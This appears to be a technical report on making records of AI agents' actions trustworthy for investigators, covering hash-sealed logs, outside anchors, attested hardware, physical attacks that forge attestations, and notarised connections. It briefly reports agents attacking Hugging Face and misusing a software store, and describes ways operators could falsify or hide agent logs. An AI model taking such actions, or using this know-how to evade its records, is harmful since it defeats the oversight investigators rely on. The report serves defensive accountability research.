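The experiment covered five harnesses and short programming tasks, with the researchers as the only operator. Agents that work for hours would probably produce more misleading differences, because harnesses shorten or summarise old messages when a conversation gets long, and shortened text already caused several of these differences in this study. None of the GPT-5.5 runs could reach an outside service other than the model, so the experiment does not show how well the ledger covers agents that send emails or make payments.

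The method's overhead is too small to be a good reason not to try it. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needs to hold 1.08 times as much data as the harness's record. The researchers' implementation held 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the system kept each version.

The study's openness about its failures makes it easier to trust. The researchers recorded 59 predictions before the later experiments, and 45 came true as written. They list the misses and released the code, the records and the provider's copies, so another team could repeat the comparison. No independent replication or detailed criticism appears to have been published by early December 2026.

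Others have proposed parts of the same arrangement. Dai and colleagues acknowledge an earlier system, AgentSight, that observed coding agents from within the operating system, and say their own addition is to compare such an outside record with the harness's record. JFrog, which makes the Artifactory store that OpenAI's agents misused, has published a design for signed records of agents' coding sessions. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) lists a proxy on the path of model and tool calls as one way to capture a session. It describes the components but reports no tests of them.

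## Logs sealed by hashes and lodged with outside parties

In the *Hearsay* experiment, the operator could have altered the outside ledger until a public service timestamped it. Many proposals for agent records likewise rely on an outsider holding a hash of the log. The hash's value as evidence depends on when the operator hands it over and whether anyone else has the entries.

### What a log can protect after a break-in

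*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log for a machine that an attacker might later take over. The machine shares a secret key with a trusted computer elsewhere and uses it to compute an authentication code for each entry. It then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. An attacker who seizes the machine finds only the key for the next entry and cannot reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, so they cannot forge earlier entries. They can still delete those entries, but the trusted computer will detect the loss when the two machines next communicate.

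From 14:06 on, the attacker controls what the machine writes, and Schneier and Kelsey saw no defence against that. In the journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), they likewise claim protection only for entries written before the takeover.

An operator under investigation owns the machine and could have kept a copy of every old key, including the first, so erasing keys does little to stop it from altering earlier entries. Schneier and Kelsey also describe two ways to get evidence off the machine. If a reliable connection is always available, the machine can send each entry to the trusted computer as it writes it. Otherwise, several machines can record one another's latest hashes, so that a rewritten log on one would conflict with the hashes stored on the others.

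### Proving that an entry is in the log

If the consultancy anchors only the last hash of a chain, the regulator needs a long stretch of the log to check one entry. With a Merkle tree, the regulator needs much less. Suppose the consultancy's log is accurate and has eight entries, the third of which is the email to the rival. Software hashes each entry to get H1 to H8, then hashes these in pairs to get H12, H34, H56 and H78. It hashes those in pairs to get H1234 and H5678, then hashes these two together to get the root, which the consultancy anchors.

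Later, the consultancy gives the regulator the email entry and an inclusion proof, which is the set of hashes needed to compute the root from the entry.

| Regulator has | Consultancy supplies | Regulator computes |
|---|---|---|
| H3, from hashing the entry | H4 | H34 |
| H34 | H12 | H1234 |
| H1234 | H5678 | The root |

If the result equals the anchored root, the entry was in the log when the consultancy anchored it. The regulator needs three hashes and sees none of the other entries. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. But an inclusion proof cannot show that something is absent. To check that the log contains no other emails, the regulator needs all eight entries.

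A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the shorter one. Suppose the consultancy had also anchored the log after six entries, when the root was the hash of H1234 and H56. The consultancy supplies H1234, H56 and H78, and the regulator checks that the first two produce the old root and that all three produce the new one. If someone has changed or removed any of the first six entries, no set of hashes will pass both checks.

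### Why Certificate Transparency works

Web browsers have relied on these proofs for years. A website's certificate is a signed file that lets a browser check that it has reached the right site. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, created a false one for Google's sites. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system in which issuers submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees and get signed receipts. In 2015 Google learned from these logs that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested.

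The logs accept false certificates as well as genuine ones. The system works because Chrome and other browsers reject certificates without a receipt from a log, so an issuer gains nothing by keeping a certificate out of the logs. The logs are also public, so a site's owner can search them for certificates it did not order.

Agent logs usually have neither advantage. Mail servers accept an agent's email without a log receipt, and the client whose bid leaked cannot search the consultancy's log. In principle, a bank or mail provider could require a receipt before carrying out an agent's request. That would probably make logs more complete than any improvement in hashing would, but only for the services that took part. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists a shared log for agents, modelled on Certificate Transparency, as future work.

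### Different logs for different people

An operator can also keep two conflicting logs. Suppose the consultancy's insurance pays out only if the agent sent the email. The consultancy could show the insurer a log with the email and the regulator a log without it. Each log has its own root, and every inclusion proof checks out against the root its recipient was given. The insurer and the regulator can detect the deception by comparing the signed roots, because no consistency proof can reconcile them.

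The regulator and the insurer may never be in contact, so some transparency logs use cosigners. A cosigner is an outside party that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after receiving a consistency proof between the two. It doesn't need to see any entries. Suppose the regulator and the insurer each accept only roots signed by three of five cosigners. To get two contradictory roots accepted, the consultancy would need three signatures on each, so at least one cosigner would have to sign both. If the rule is four of five, at least three cosigners would have to sign both.

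A public blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers and very hard to rewrite, achieves much the same by showing everybody a single list.

### How *Agent Flight Recorder* works

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and the Vienna University of Economics and Business published *Agent Flight Recorder* in September 2026. They consider an attacker who takes over the agent's machine and then edits, deletes or reorders log entries, or shows different people different versions of the log. Following Schneier and Kelsey, they guarantee nothing about entries written after the takeover.

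For each action, the recorder stores the tool call the model proposed, any policy checks and human approval, the command that ran, and its effects. It also stores the sources the agent used, the software versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. It omits the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. METR drew its conclusions about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely from the agents' reasoning, so such a log would have been much less useful for determining their motive.

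The contents of each action can go into encrypted storage, while a separate short record holds their hash, the time and the tool's name. In the main tests, the recorder builds a Merkle tree from every 100 records, hashes its root together with the previous batch's hash, and publishes the result on a blockchain. If a whole batch disappears, the next published hash can't be recomputed from the operator's remaining records.

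The researchers tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten different positions.

| Tampering | Caught with a hash chain | Caught with Merkle trees added | Caught with blockchain anchors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Producing a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

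There were no false alarms. The hash chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash.

The first three rows are less impressive than they look because those changes left the surrounding hashes as they were. An operator with full control would recompute the hashes, producing a second version of the log. The last row therefore matters most when the operator is dishonest, and only the outside anchors caught that change. Even with anchors, the investigator has to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, because an operator could run a second recorder under another account. The investigator should insist on an account that the operator declared before the incident.

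Structured records also make a log easier to search. In one planted incident, a text search of an ordinary log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant record. The researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, so a real investigation would probably go less smoothly.

The recorder took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain but $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of it. These prices are projections based on assumed fees and 100 transactions measured on a test network.

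### What ten-minute anchors protect

Suppose the consultancy's harness did record the email at 14:07, and the consultancy normally anchors its log every ten minutes, at 14:00, 14:10, 14:20 and so on. At the projected prices, a day's 144 anchors would cost about 33 cents in total on the cheaper network and $991 on Ethereum.

| What the consultancy does | When | What the regulator can detect |
|---|---|---|
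| Deletes the email entry and recomputes the hashes | 14:09 | Nothing, because the 14:10 anchor covers the altered log |
| Deletes the email entry | 14:15 | The remaining entries do not produce the 14:10 root |
| Rewrites the 14:11 entry about the summary | 14:15 | Nothing |
| Deletes every entry from 14:00 to 14:10 | The next day | An anchor at 14:10 with no entries to match |
| Skips the 14:10 anchor and deletes the email entry | 14:15 | A missing anchor, if the regulator knows the schedule |

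The consultancy can rewrite anything it has logged since the last anchor undetected. After 14:10 it can still delete the email entry, but the log will no longer match the anchored hash. The regulator would then know that someone had changed the record of those ten minutes, but not what it originally contained.

A skipped anchor is harder to interpret. *Agent Flight Recorder* lets agents keep working when the blockchain is unavailable, so a late anchor may have an innocent cause. The researchers acknowledge that an operator could also delay anchors on purpose, and they suggest that somebody monitor how regularly anchors appear. A regulator could require operators to report outages as they happen, which would make an excuse invented later less believable.

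### False entries from the start

Shorter intervals don't help if the harness never logs the email, or logs it as going to the client. The hashes then cover the false version from the start and still verify, as they did for the 28 records that Dai and colleagues falsified. In Schneier and Kelsey's terms, the attacker controlled the machine before the first entry.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says an agent's usual log is more like a logbook written by an aircraft's crew than a flight recorder, which its manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. Despite its name, *Agent Flight Recorder* is also closer to a logbook, though one whose pages the crew can't replace without detection.

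A false log may still help the regulator if its hash was lodged with an outside party. The consultancy had to settle on its version by 14:10, before it could know what the rival's mail provider would hand over, and it cannot later change the log to fit that evidence. If the log shows no email but the provider's records identify the agent as the sender, the consultancy cannot blame the gap on a later loss of data.

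### Who should hold the outside copy

The holder's identity matters most if the operator destroys its own log.

| Outside holder | What it receives | What survives if the operator destroys everything it has | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp service | A hash | Possibly nothing, since the operator may hold the only signed timestamp | The investigator must trust the service's clock and key |
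| Public ledger | A hash | The hash and its time | Outsiders can see when the operator anchors |
| Custodian | Full entries, as the operator writes them | The entries received so far | The custodian holds confidential data |

*Agent Flight Recorder* argues that with a public ledger, two companies in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand whose service to trust. This is useful to companies but matters less to a regulator, which can name an acceptable timestamp service in its rules. The researchers acknowledge that a timestamp service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on one, and they did not test their system against either.

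If outside parties hold only a log's hash, an operator may prefer to lose a damaging log. The ledger will still show that the log existed, but the operator will have to explain a missing file instead of a leaked bid. If a custodian holds the full entries, losing the operator's copy no longer hides them. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs recovered the crash data because a second copy had survived in the car's computer, where Tesla could no longer delete it.

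Giving the log to an outside custodian discloses confidential information, which in the consultancy's case includes the takeover bid. The consultancy could encrypt the entries first, but if it held the only key, it could make the log unreadable by destroying that key. It could instead give the key to another outsider, such as a law firm. Neither outsider could then read the log alone, and a court could order both to cooperate.

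*Agent Flight Recorder* derives a separate key for each event, which is another way to limit what an auditor sees. An operator can disclose three events out of a thousand and keep the rest secret. This works only while the operator cooperates. The operator can refuse to hand over a key, and an auditor who obtains a batch's key through a court order can read the whole batch.

Even hashes show the public how busy an agent is if the operator anchors them after every 100 events. Anchoring at fixed times would avoid this. Fees are low and the amount of data is small, so cost is not a strong argument against anchoring. Full custody is harder to justify for every agent. It seems most reasonable where an agent can do serious harm and the operator would have a strong reason to lose the record.

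### Standards for agent records

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has completed much of the groundwork for transparency services but has not adopted a format for agent records. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so a draft on its website may represent only its authors' views. A working-group draft, by contrast, has the backing of a group that the IETF set up to work on the subject.

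*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) group's architecture for signed statements about products such as software. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service, which adds it to a log and returns a receipt that anyone can check.

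| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Architecture for transparency services | Published standard, mid-2026 |
| Format for receipts | Published standard, 30 June 2026 |
| Web interface for submitting statements | Working-group draft, approved and awaiting publication in July 2026 |
| Receipts from Microsoft's ledger software | Working-group draft, under final review in July 2026 |
| Format for records of agent conversations | Individual submission, February 2026 |
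| Agent records held by a custodian | Individual submission, April 2026 |
| Architecture for auditing agents | Individual submission, revised September 2026 |

In slides from the group's meeting on 24 July, the chairs asked whether the group should wind down, take on new subjects or keep a list of uses that other groups could develop (IETF, 2026). Developers at the meeting reported that they had registered one signed statement with two independent services and verified both receipts. An operator that did this would give investigators a second log to consult if one service proved dishonest.

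*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a common format for prompts, replies, tool calls, results and reasoning. The draft states that a valid signature does not guarantee that a record is true, and that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries. The slides presented at an IETF meeting in March nevertheless offered "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". The draft also calls for software to sign only at the end of a conversation or at set checkpoints, so an operator can rewrite everything recorded since the last signature.

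The draft *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) describes the custodian's role most clearly. The operator signs a record of each consequential action, and an independent custodian keeps the sequence of records and issues receipts. But the custodian receives the agent's raw input and output only as hashes, with optional summaries. If the consultancy destroyed its files, the custodian could show that the agent had used the email tool but could not produce the email.

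Emirdag also relies on gaps in the numbering to reveal suppressed records, even if the recording software is compromised. But an action that never received a number leaves no gap. Emirdag is franker about collusion, conceding that an operator and custodian who work together can fabricate or suppress records without detection. The draft requires the custodian to have no financial interest in the agent's behaviour, but an operator that chooses and pays its custodian could still pressure it.

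*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) comes closer to what the consultancy's regulator needs. Users, agents and outside services each record their own part of an interaction, and a shared identifier links the records. In the paper's example, a user asks for a cheap flight, the request passes through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The linked records could show which agent went wrong. The design also allows each agent to use a store run by its own operator, though Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this requires more trust in that operator.

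In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a session to form a working group on such records, with support from Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. An operator can already use the published standards to lodge agent records with an outside service, but it still has to choose which actions to record and in what detail.

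## Agents run inside attested hardware

Anchoring does not help if the operator's harness wrote a false log. Remote attestation is meant to fix this by letting an outsider check which program was running. It depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The platform that provides the TEE signs a statement identifying the program inside. If the regulator had examined the consultancy's logging program and could confirm that exactly this program had run the agent, a log without the 14:07 email would be evidence that the agent had not sent the email through that program.

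This evidence is reliable only if the hardware is secure. In October 2025, researchers disclosed that they had forged attestations using physical access to a server and equipment that cost less than $1,000.

### How Proof-of-Guardrail works

Companies that offer agents often promise that a guardrail, a program that screens what the agent says or does, checks every reply. Their customers cannot see whether it runs. Jin, Duan and colleagues built a system that lets a developer prove that the guardrail runs without revealing the agent's private instructions (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026). They ran OpenClaw agents on Amazon Web Services in an enclave, an isolated compartment.

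1. The developer publishes the source code of a wrapper, a program that contains the guardrail and handles everything that enters or leaves the agent.
2. AWS's system loads the wrapper into the enclave and computes a hash of it, known as the measurement.
3. The developer loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
4. When a user sends a message, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and hashes the message together with the reply.
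5. AWS's system signs a document containing the measurement and this second hash, using a key that the developer cannot reach.
6. The user checks the signature against AWS's published certificate, the measurement against one computed from the public source code, and the second hash against the message and reply.

The user needs both the measurement and the second hash. Anyone could hash a message and a reply, so the hash alone doesn't show that the guardrail ran. If the measurement matches, the user can read the code that computed the hash and see that it runs the guardrail first.

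Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the reply in another 100. The checks detected the change every time. These trials confirm that the software works as designed, but they provide little evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker, who would look for a way around the checks.

Running inside the enclave made replies and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower, although times varied so much that these percentages are rough. The average reply to one set of test messages took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing each attestation took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took the user about 5 milliseconds. The protected machine cost 19 cents an hour, or roughly $140 a month, which a consultancy handling takeover bids could easily afford. That hourly price is 18.5 times that of a small machine that can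 run OpenClaw without protection.

The guardrails were much less reliable than the proof that they had run. One of them, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe content in the test. A malicious developer can also study a public guardrail until they find a way past it, so Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. This warning matters less to an investigator, who wants to know what the agent did and can learn that from a complete log.

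### What an attested logger would add

An operator could put a logging program where Jin and colleagues put the guardrail. The consultancy's wrapper would write each tool call to a log before carrying it out, and the signed document would include the log's latest hash. The regulator could read the wrapper's source code, compute the measurement and confirm that the wrapper had written the log.

Zhao's proof that an operator's log cannot establish its own completeness assumes that the operator can omit entries. If the hardware is sound, the consultancy cannot omit them, because it does not control the program that writes the log. The log then works like a record kept by an independent party of every action that passes through the wrapper, which is considerably better than what hashes and anchors provide.

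The attested log covers only actions inside the enclave, so it would correctly omit the email if an employee or a second copy of the agent sent it from an ordinary machine. To prevent this, the consultancy could keep the mail account's password only inside the enclave. But an administrator can usually reset a password, so the regulator would also want the account's sign-in history from the mail provider.

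The measured program may also have faults. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, explains that attestation proves what code the machine loaded, "not that the code is correct". An attested copy of SWE-agent would have lost the same tool calls that Dai and colleagues found missing, and every signature would still have been valid. In Proof-of-Guardrail, the developer adds the private agent after the measurement, so an agent that can run commands inside the enclave may be able to get around the wrapper. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text prompts that the enclave cannot execute. A coding agent has to run commands, so its operator would need to run them in a separate sandbox.

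A sound program can still receive false information. Suppose the consultancy's own document server gives the agent an address list that shows the rival as the client. The log will accurately record that the agent emailed "the client". When information comes from an outside website, the wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine site, and some designs use an enclave purely as a relay for web traffic. The investigator has no such check for data from the operator's own systems.

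The operator also decides which attestations to hand over. If the consultancy's enclave signs each step of a four-step run separately, the consultancy can hand over the first three attestations and withhold the fourth. Numbering the attestations would not reveal that the last one was missing, or that the consultancy had never mentioned an entire run. Depositing each attestation with an outside party as the enclave produces it would help expose both omissions.

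Attestation is also harder to verify after the fact. A verifier checking a running machine sends a random number, which the hardware includes in the signed statement so that nobody can reuse an old one. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* tested this with a software imitation of a security chip. The checks caught an old statement offered in answer to a new number, a simulated change of model, and a forged account of what the agent had done. But a regulator who arrives months after the email did not send a number at the time. Somebody outside the consultancy would have had to send one that afternoon, or timestamp the statement then.

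### Omega

The agent in Proof-of-Guardrail called OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the attestation covered the program that made the calls but not the model that answered them. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which also attests the model and the GPU it runs on. Omega runs the agents in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a TEE, and connects it to an Nvidia GPU that has its own protections.

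For each task, Omega produces a signed report with hashes of the agent's code, the model, the policy, the user's input and the result. Its policy engine, which runs outside the agent, checks every tool call before Omega carries it out. A log records the calls and the engine's decisions. The storage system numbers the log's entries with a protected counter so that the host cannot substitute an older copy of the log. In the consultancy's case, the regulator could confirm which model had asked to send the email and whether the policy allowed emails to strangers.

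| Operation | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| One step of an agent's task | 7% longer than on ordinary virtual machines, 36% longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation |
| Attesting the platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Attesting the model | 15.6 seconds |
| Attesting the agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Attesting an input and its result | About 0.2 seconds |
| Checking a tool call against the policy | 0.04 seconds |

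The step times exclude hashing these components. Omega can reuse earlier results until something changes, so most of the attestation delays need not recur.

Bodea and colleagues also planted malicious instructions in the agents' context. Without a policy, 98% of these attacks succeeded, compared with none when a policy was in place, although blocking the attacks in one of the five categories depended on a user refusing permission. The researchers wrote the policies for attacks they had designed, so this result is weak evidence about attacks that nobody has anticipated.

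The prototype was incomplete, which matters more to an investigator. The researchers tested it without the hardware barrier that is supposed to keep agents away from the logging and policy software, and without the start-up procedure that measures that software. They estimated that the barrier would add at most 0.03% to the running time, so speed is probably not an obstacle. They also used a formal verification tool to prove that a user who accepts a report has a result from a genuine copy of Omega, if the hardware's attestations are sound. Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks.

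### What the TEE.fail researchers could forge

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise the physical attack they disclosed in October 2025. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000 and say a hobbyist could do the same.

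Researchers extracted attestation keys from an Intel server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With these keys, they could sign a valid attestation for any program, including one running outside a TEE. They could also present an Nvidia GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run AI software without any protection while passing Nvidia's checks.

The result for AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered a signing key from software inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, which breaks secrecy but is not the same as forging AMD's attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that comes much closer to forgery on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. An attacker who can exploit outdated firmware can extract the secret behind the processor's attestation keys using software alone, without opening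 the case.

Suppose the consultancy owned its server and had extracted the attestation key. After the client complained, the consultancy could write a new log without the email and sign a statement that the approved logging program had produced it. The signature, measurement and hash would all pass the regulator's checks. Only an outside anchor from 14:10 would expose the new log, so attested logs still need outside timestamps.

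### When the suspect owns the machines

Intel and AMD both treat such physical attacks as out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change its position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for SEV-SNP. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it cannot repair the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

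The chipmakers' position makes sense for the customers they had in mind. A bank that rents a cloud machine worries about other tenants and about faulty or malicious software on the host, but it normally trusts the cloud company to guard the building. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the same company usually owns the hardware and runs the software that manages the virtual machines, and that the design trusts the company as owner of the hardware but not as operator of that software.

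When the operator under investigation owns its machines, the company with a motive to falsify the record is also the one that the design trusts not to tamper with the hardware. It can give its engineers physical access to the machines for as long as it wants. Intel (2025) advises anyone relying on an attestation to understand how well the platform is physically protected. A regulator following that advice would have to conclude that the machines have no physical protection from the operator.

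Attestation still makes tampering harder, even when the operator can extract the key. One person can delete a line from a log in a few seconds, and the company can later call it an accident. Extracting a key requires equipment, skill and a deliberate plan, and someone involved may talk. A consultancy whose agent leaked a bid by mistake might well not go that far, but a large AI developer with a great deal at stake could easily do it. The attack takes only about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual.

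### Machines hosted by a third party

The most practical remedy at present is to keep the machine where the operator cannot physically reach it. If the consultancy rents a server in a cloud company's data centre, the consultancy's employees cannot attach anything to it. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, reasoning that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and business than it could gain by attacking its own machines.

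Proof-of-Guardrail already works this way. AWS owns the machine, measures the program and signs the result. AWS's enclaves do not encrypt memory, so an AWS employee with physical access could defeat them, and the regulator has to trust AWS entirely. In a dispute over a leaked bid, that seems better than trusting the operator, because AWS has little reason to protect one consultancy and would risk its reputation by doing so.

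The argument gets weaker as the host's financial stake in the operator grows. A cloud company that has invested in an AI developer, or earns much of its revenue from it, has an interest in the outcome of an investigation. An investigator should ask about such ties before treating the host as neutral, much as an auditor would ask who owns a company that confirms a debt.

The regulator also has to establish that the attested machine was in the host's data centre. Cloud companies differ in what they will sign, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares them as of the first half of 2026.

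| Host | Signed evidence that the machine is the host's | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Yes, as part of the attestation | No encrypted memory |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes, through a virtual security chip | Outsiders cannot match Microsoft's running software to its published code |
| Google Cloud's confidential virtual machines | No, though Google was reportedly working on it | A private server could produce the same attestation |
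| OVH and OpenMetal, smaller hosts | No | A private server could produce the same attestation |

Google does sign statements for a more restricted service that runs customers' packaged programs. Another concern in the article is that governments could secretly order a cloud company to hand over data. Such an order would endanger the secrecy of the client's bid more than the regulator's evidence about who leaked it.

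Hosting is a poor fit for a developer that runs unreleased models in its own data centres, since the developer would have to move those models to another company's machines. Such a developer might prefer cryptographic proofs of the computation, which need no trusted hardware.

### Proof of location and ownership

Ordinary attestation identifies the program and the processor but not the building they are in. The consultancy could therefore run the agent on a server in its own basement, present a valid attestation from that server, and claim that the agent ran on a cloud company's machines. Several groups have tried to make attestation cover location too.

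Rezabek and colleagues combine the processor's attestation with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records how a machine started up. The host certifies the TPM, and the protocol checks that both attestations come from the same physical machine. The team built the protocol on Google's Intel servers. The TPM also needs protection, and the Trusted Computing Group's draft *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (May 2026) describes a way to secure its connection to the processor against physical attack.

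Other designs do not use the TPM. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The specification is a draft from July. According to Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's community forum, the first version of Intel's tool extracts machine identifiers but does not yet produce the signed statements.

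*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) applies the same idea to processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, although the Arm tests used an emulator. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. A verifier checks the attestation as usual, then compares the identifier in it with the organisation's certificate. This adds about 5 milliseconds, whereas going through a TPM takes 300 to 550 milliseconds.

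The comparison works even if somebody has stolen a key. The chipmaker's certificates tie each key to one processor, so the consultancy cannot use a key extracted from its basement server to produce an attestation for a processor on the cloud company's list. The comparison can fail if somebody attacked a machine before the host acquired it, so Sakurai recommends that the host reset the machine's identity data when installing it.

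It matters to an investigator who signs the servers' certificates. Sakurai assumes that no attacker can physically reach the organisation's machines. The host has to sign, because if the consultancy signs certificates for its own servers, it proves only that the suspect owns them, which is the situation that worried the regulator.

Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of blockchain companies and others, inspect machines in person rather than relying on the owner. They record where a machine's processor is and vote on adding the machine to a shared register. Inspections are slow, and the developer at Ritual reported that nobody could yet search the register. Still, a visit by someone who does not work for the host is better evidence than the host's signature alone, at least for the day of the visit.

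Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each AI chip by its physical peculiarities instead of a stored key, because someone who has the chip may be able to extract the key. The method recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but it is too early to say whether it would work across a data centre with tens of thousands of them.

### Tamper-evident enclosures and newer chips

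If the operator keeps its own machines, the hardware has to resist tampering by its owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with its memory and a second processor that signs claims about the chip's work. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the signing key. The owner could still destroy the device, but could not extract the key and use it to sign false records.

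This remains a proposal, and others are wary of depending on it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for guards, access controls and inspections so that seals and hardware keys are not the only defence. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, the speaker proposes extending attestation to a whole data centre and adding tamper-evident security cameras that third parties could access. This seems the right direction, because a camera can show that somebody opened a server even if the server's attestation still passes.

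New processors may eventually help, but more encryption is not enough by itself. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection between its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. That protects more of the system than earlier products did. But the memory in the TEE.fail experiments was also encrypted, and the attack succeeded because of the kind of encryption the chipmakers chose. An investigator would want to know whether anyone has tried a similar physical attack on the new machines.

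Intel recommends using an integrity feature already in its recent server processors to defend against Battering RAM, a related attack from 2025. Intel does not claim that the feature stops TEE.fail, which works on the same processors. Intel once sold a TEE for personal computers that resisted such attacks, but that version could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version protects up to a terabyte, and Chuang and colleagues say that combining that capacity with the older protection needs more research. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

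The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open hardware that would not require trust in a chipmaker or host. Its signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and the full processor still needs a feasibility study. Companies keep servers for years, so investigators will encounter machines vulnerable to the known attacks long after a better design goes on sale.

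## Notarised connections between an agent and outside services

Most agents exchange data with companies other than their operator. An agent may use a model hosted by one company, fetch prices from another and place orders with a third. If an outside party, called a notary, takes part in these encrypted sessions and signs a commitment to the data exchanged, an investigator can check the exchanges without relying on protected hardware.

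In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to whole agent runs, partly because developers had reportedly impersonated their own "autonomous" agents for financial gain. VET, short for verifiable execution traces, assumes that the operator is malicious and may swap the model, alter the agent's inputs, or invent and hide outputs. It also assumes that the outside services work as specified and do not collude with the operator. The consultancy accused of leaking its client's bid fits these assumptions if it rents its model.

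### Why a saved web session proves nothing

Suppose the consultancy saved its agent's exchange with the model provider, and the saved copy includes a reply from the model with a request to send the summary to the client. The exchange used TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. At the start of a TLS session, the two computers agree on secret keys. Each message then carries a code computed with a key, so the recipient can tell that nobody altered it on the way. But both computers have the same keys, so the consultancy could write a reply the model never produced and compute a valid code for it. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a record to a screenshot of a bank balance, which the account holder could have edited.

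If the server signed its replies with a key that only it held, the consultancy could not forge them. TLS does not include such signatures. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a modified version, TLS-N, that adds them, but every website would have to upgrade to it.

### How a notary takes part

VET uses TLSNotary, software from a research lab of the Ethereum Foundation. TLSNotary never gives the client, here the operator's harness, sole control of the session keys. The harness and a notary hold separate shares of the keys, and neither share reveals anything by itself. If the key were 17, for example, the harness might hold 62 and the notary 55. These add up to 117, and the last two digits are the key. Either share alone could belong to any key from 0 to 99. Real keys are far longer, and the two sides compute with their shares without revealing them to each other.

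1. The harness and the notary jointly open a session with the outside service. The service sees an ordinary connection and needs no changes.
2. They jointly encrypt the request and process the reply, but only the harness can read the text.
3. The notary signs commitments to the exchange and to the service's identity. A commitment fixes the contents without revealing them.
4. Later, the operator discloses selected parts. It can show the model's reply and hide the password for its account.
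5. The investigator checks the notary's signature, the service's certificate, and whether the disclosed text matches the commitment.

Nobody can notarise a session after it has ended, so the consultancy would have had to arrange for a notary before it knew of any complaint. A regulator who acted as the notary would not need to trust anyone else, but one who reads the record months later has to trust the notary, because a notary and an operator working together can invent an entire session.

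### From single calls to a whole run

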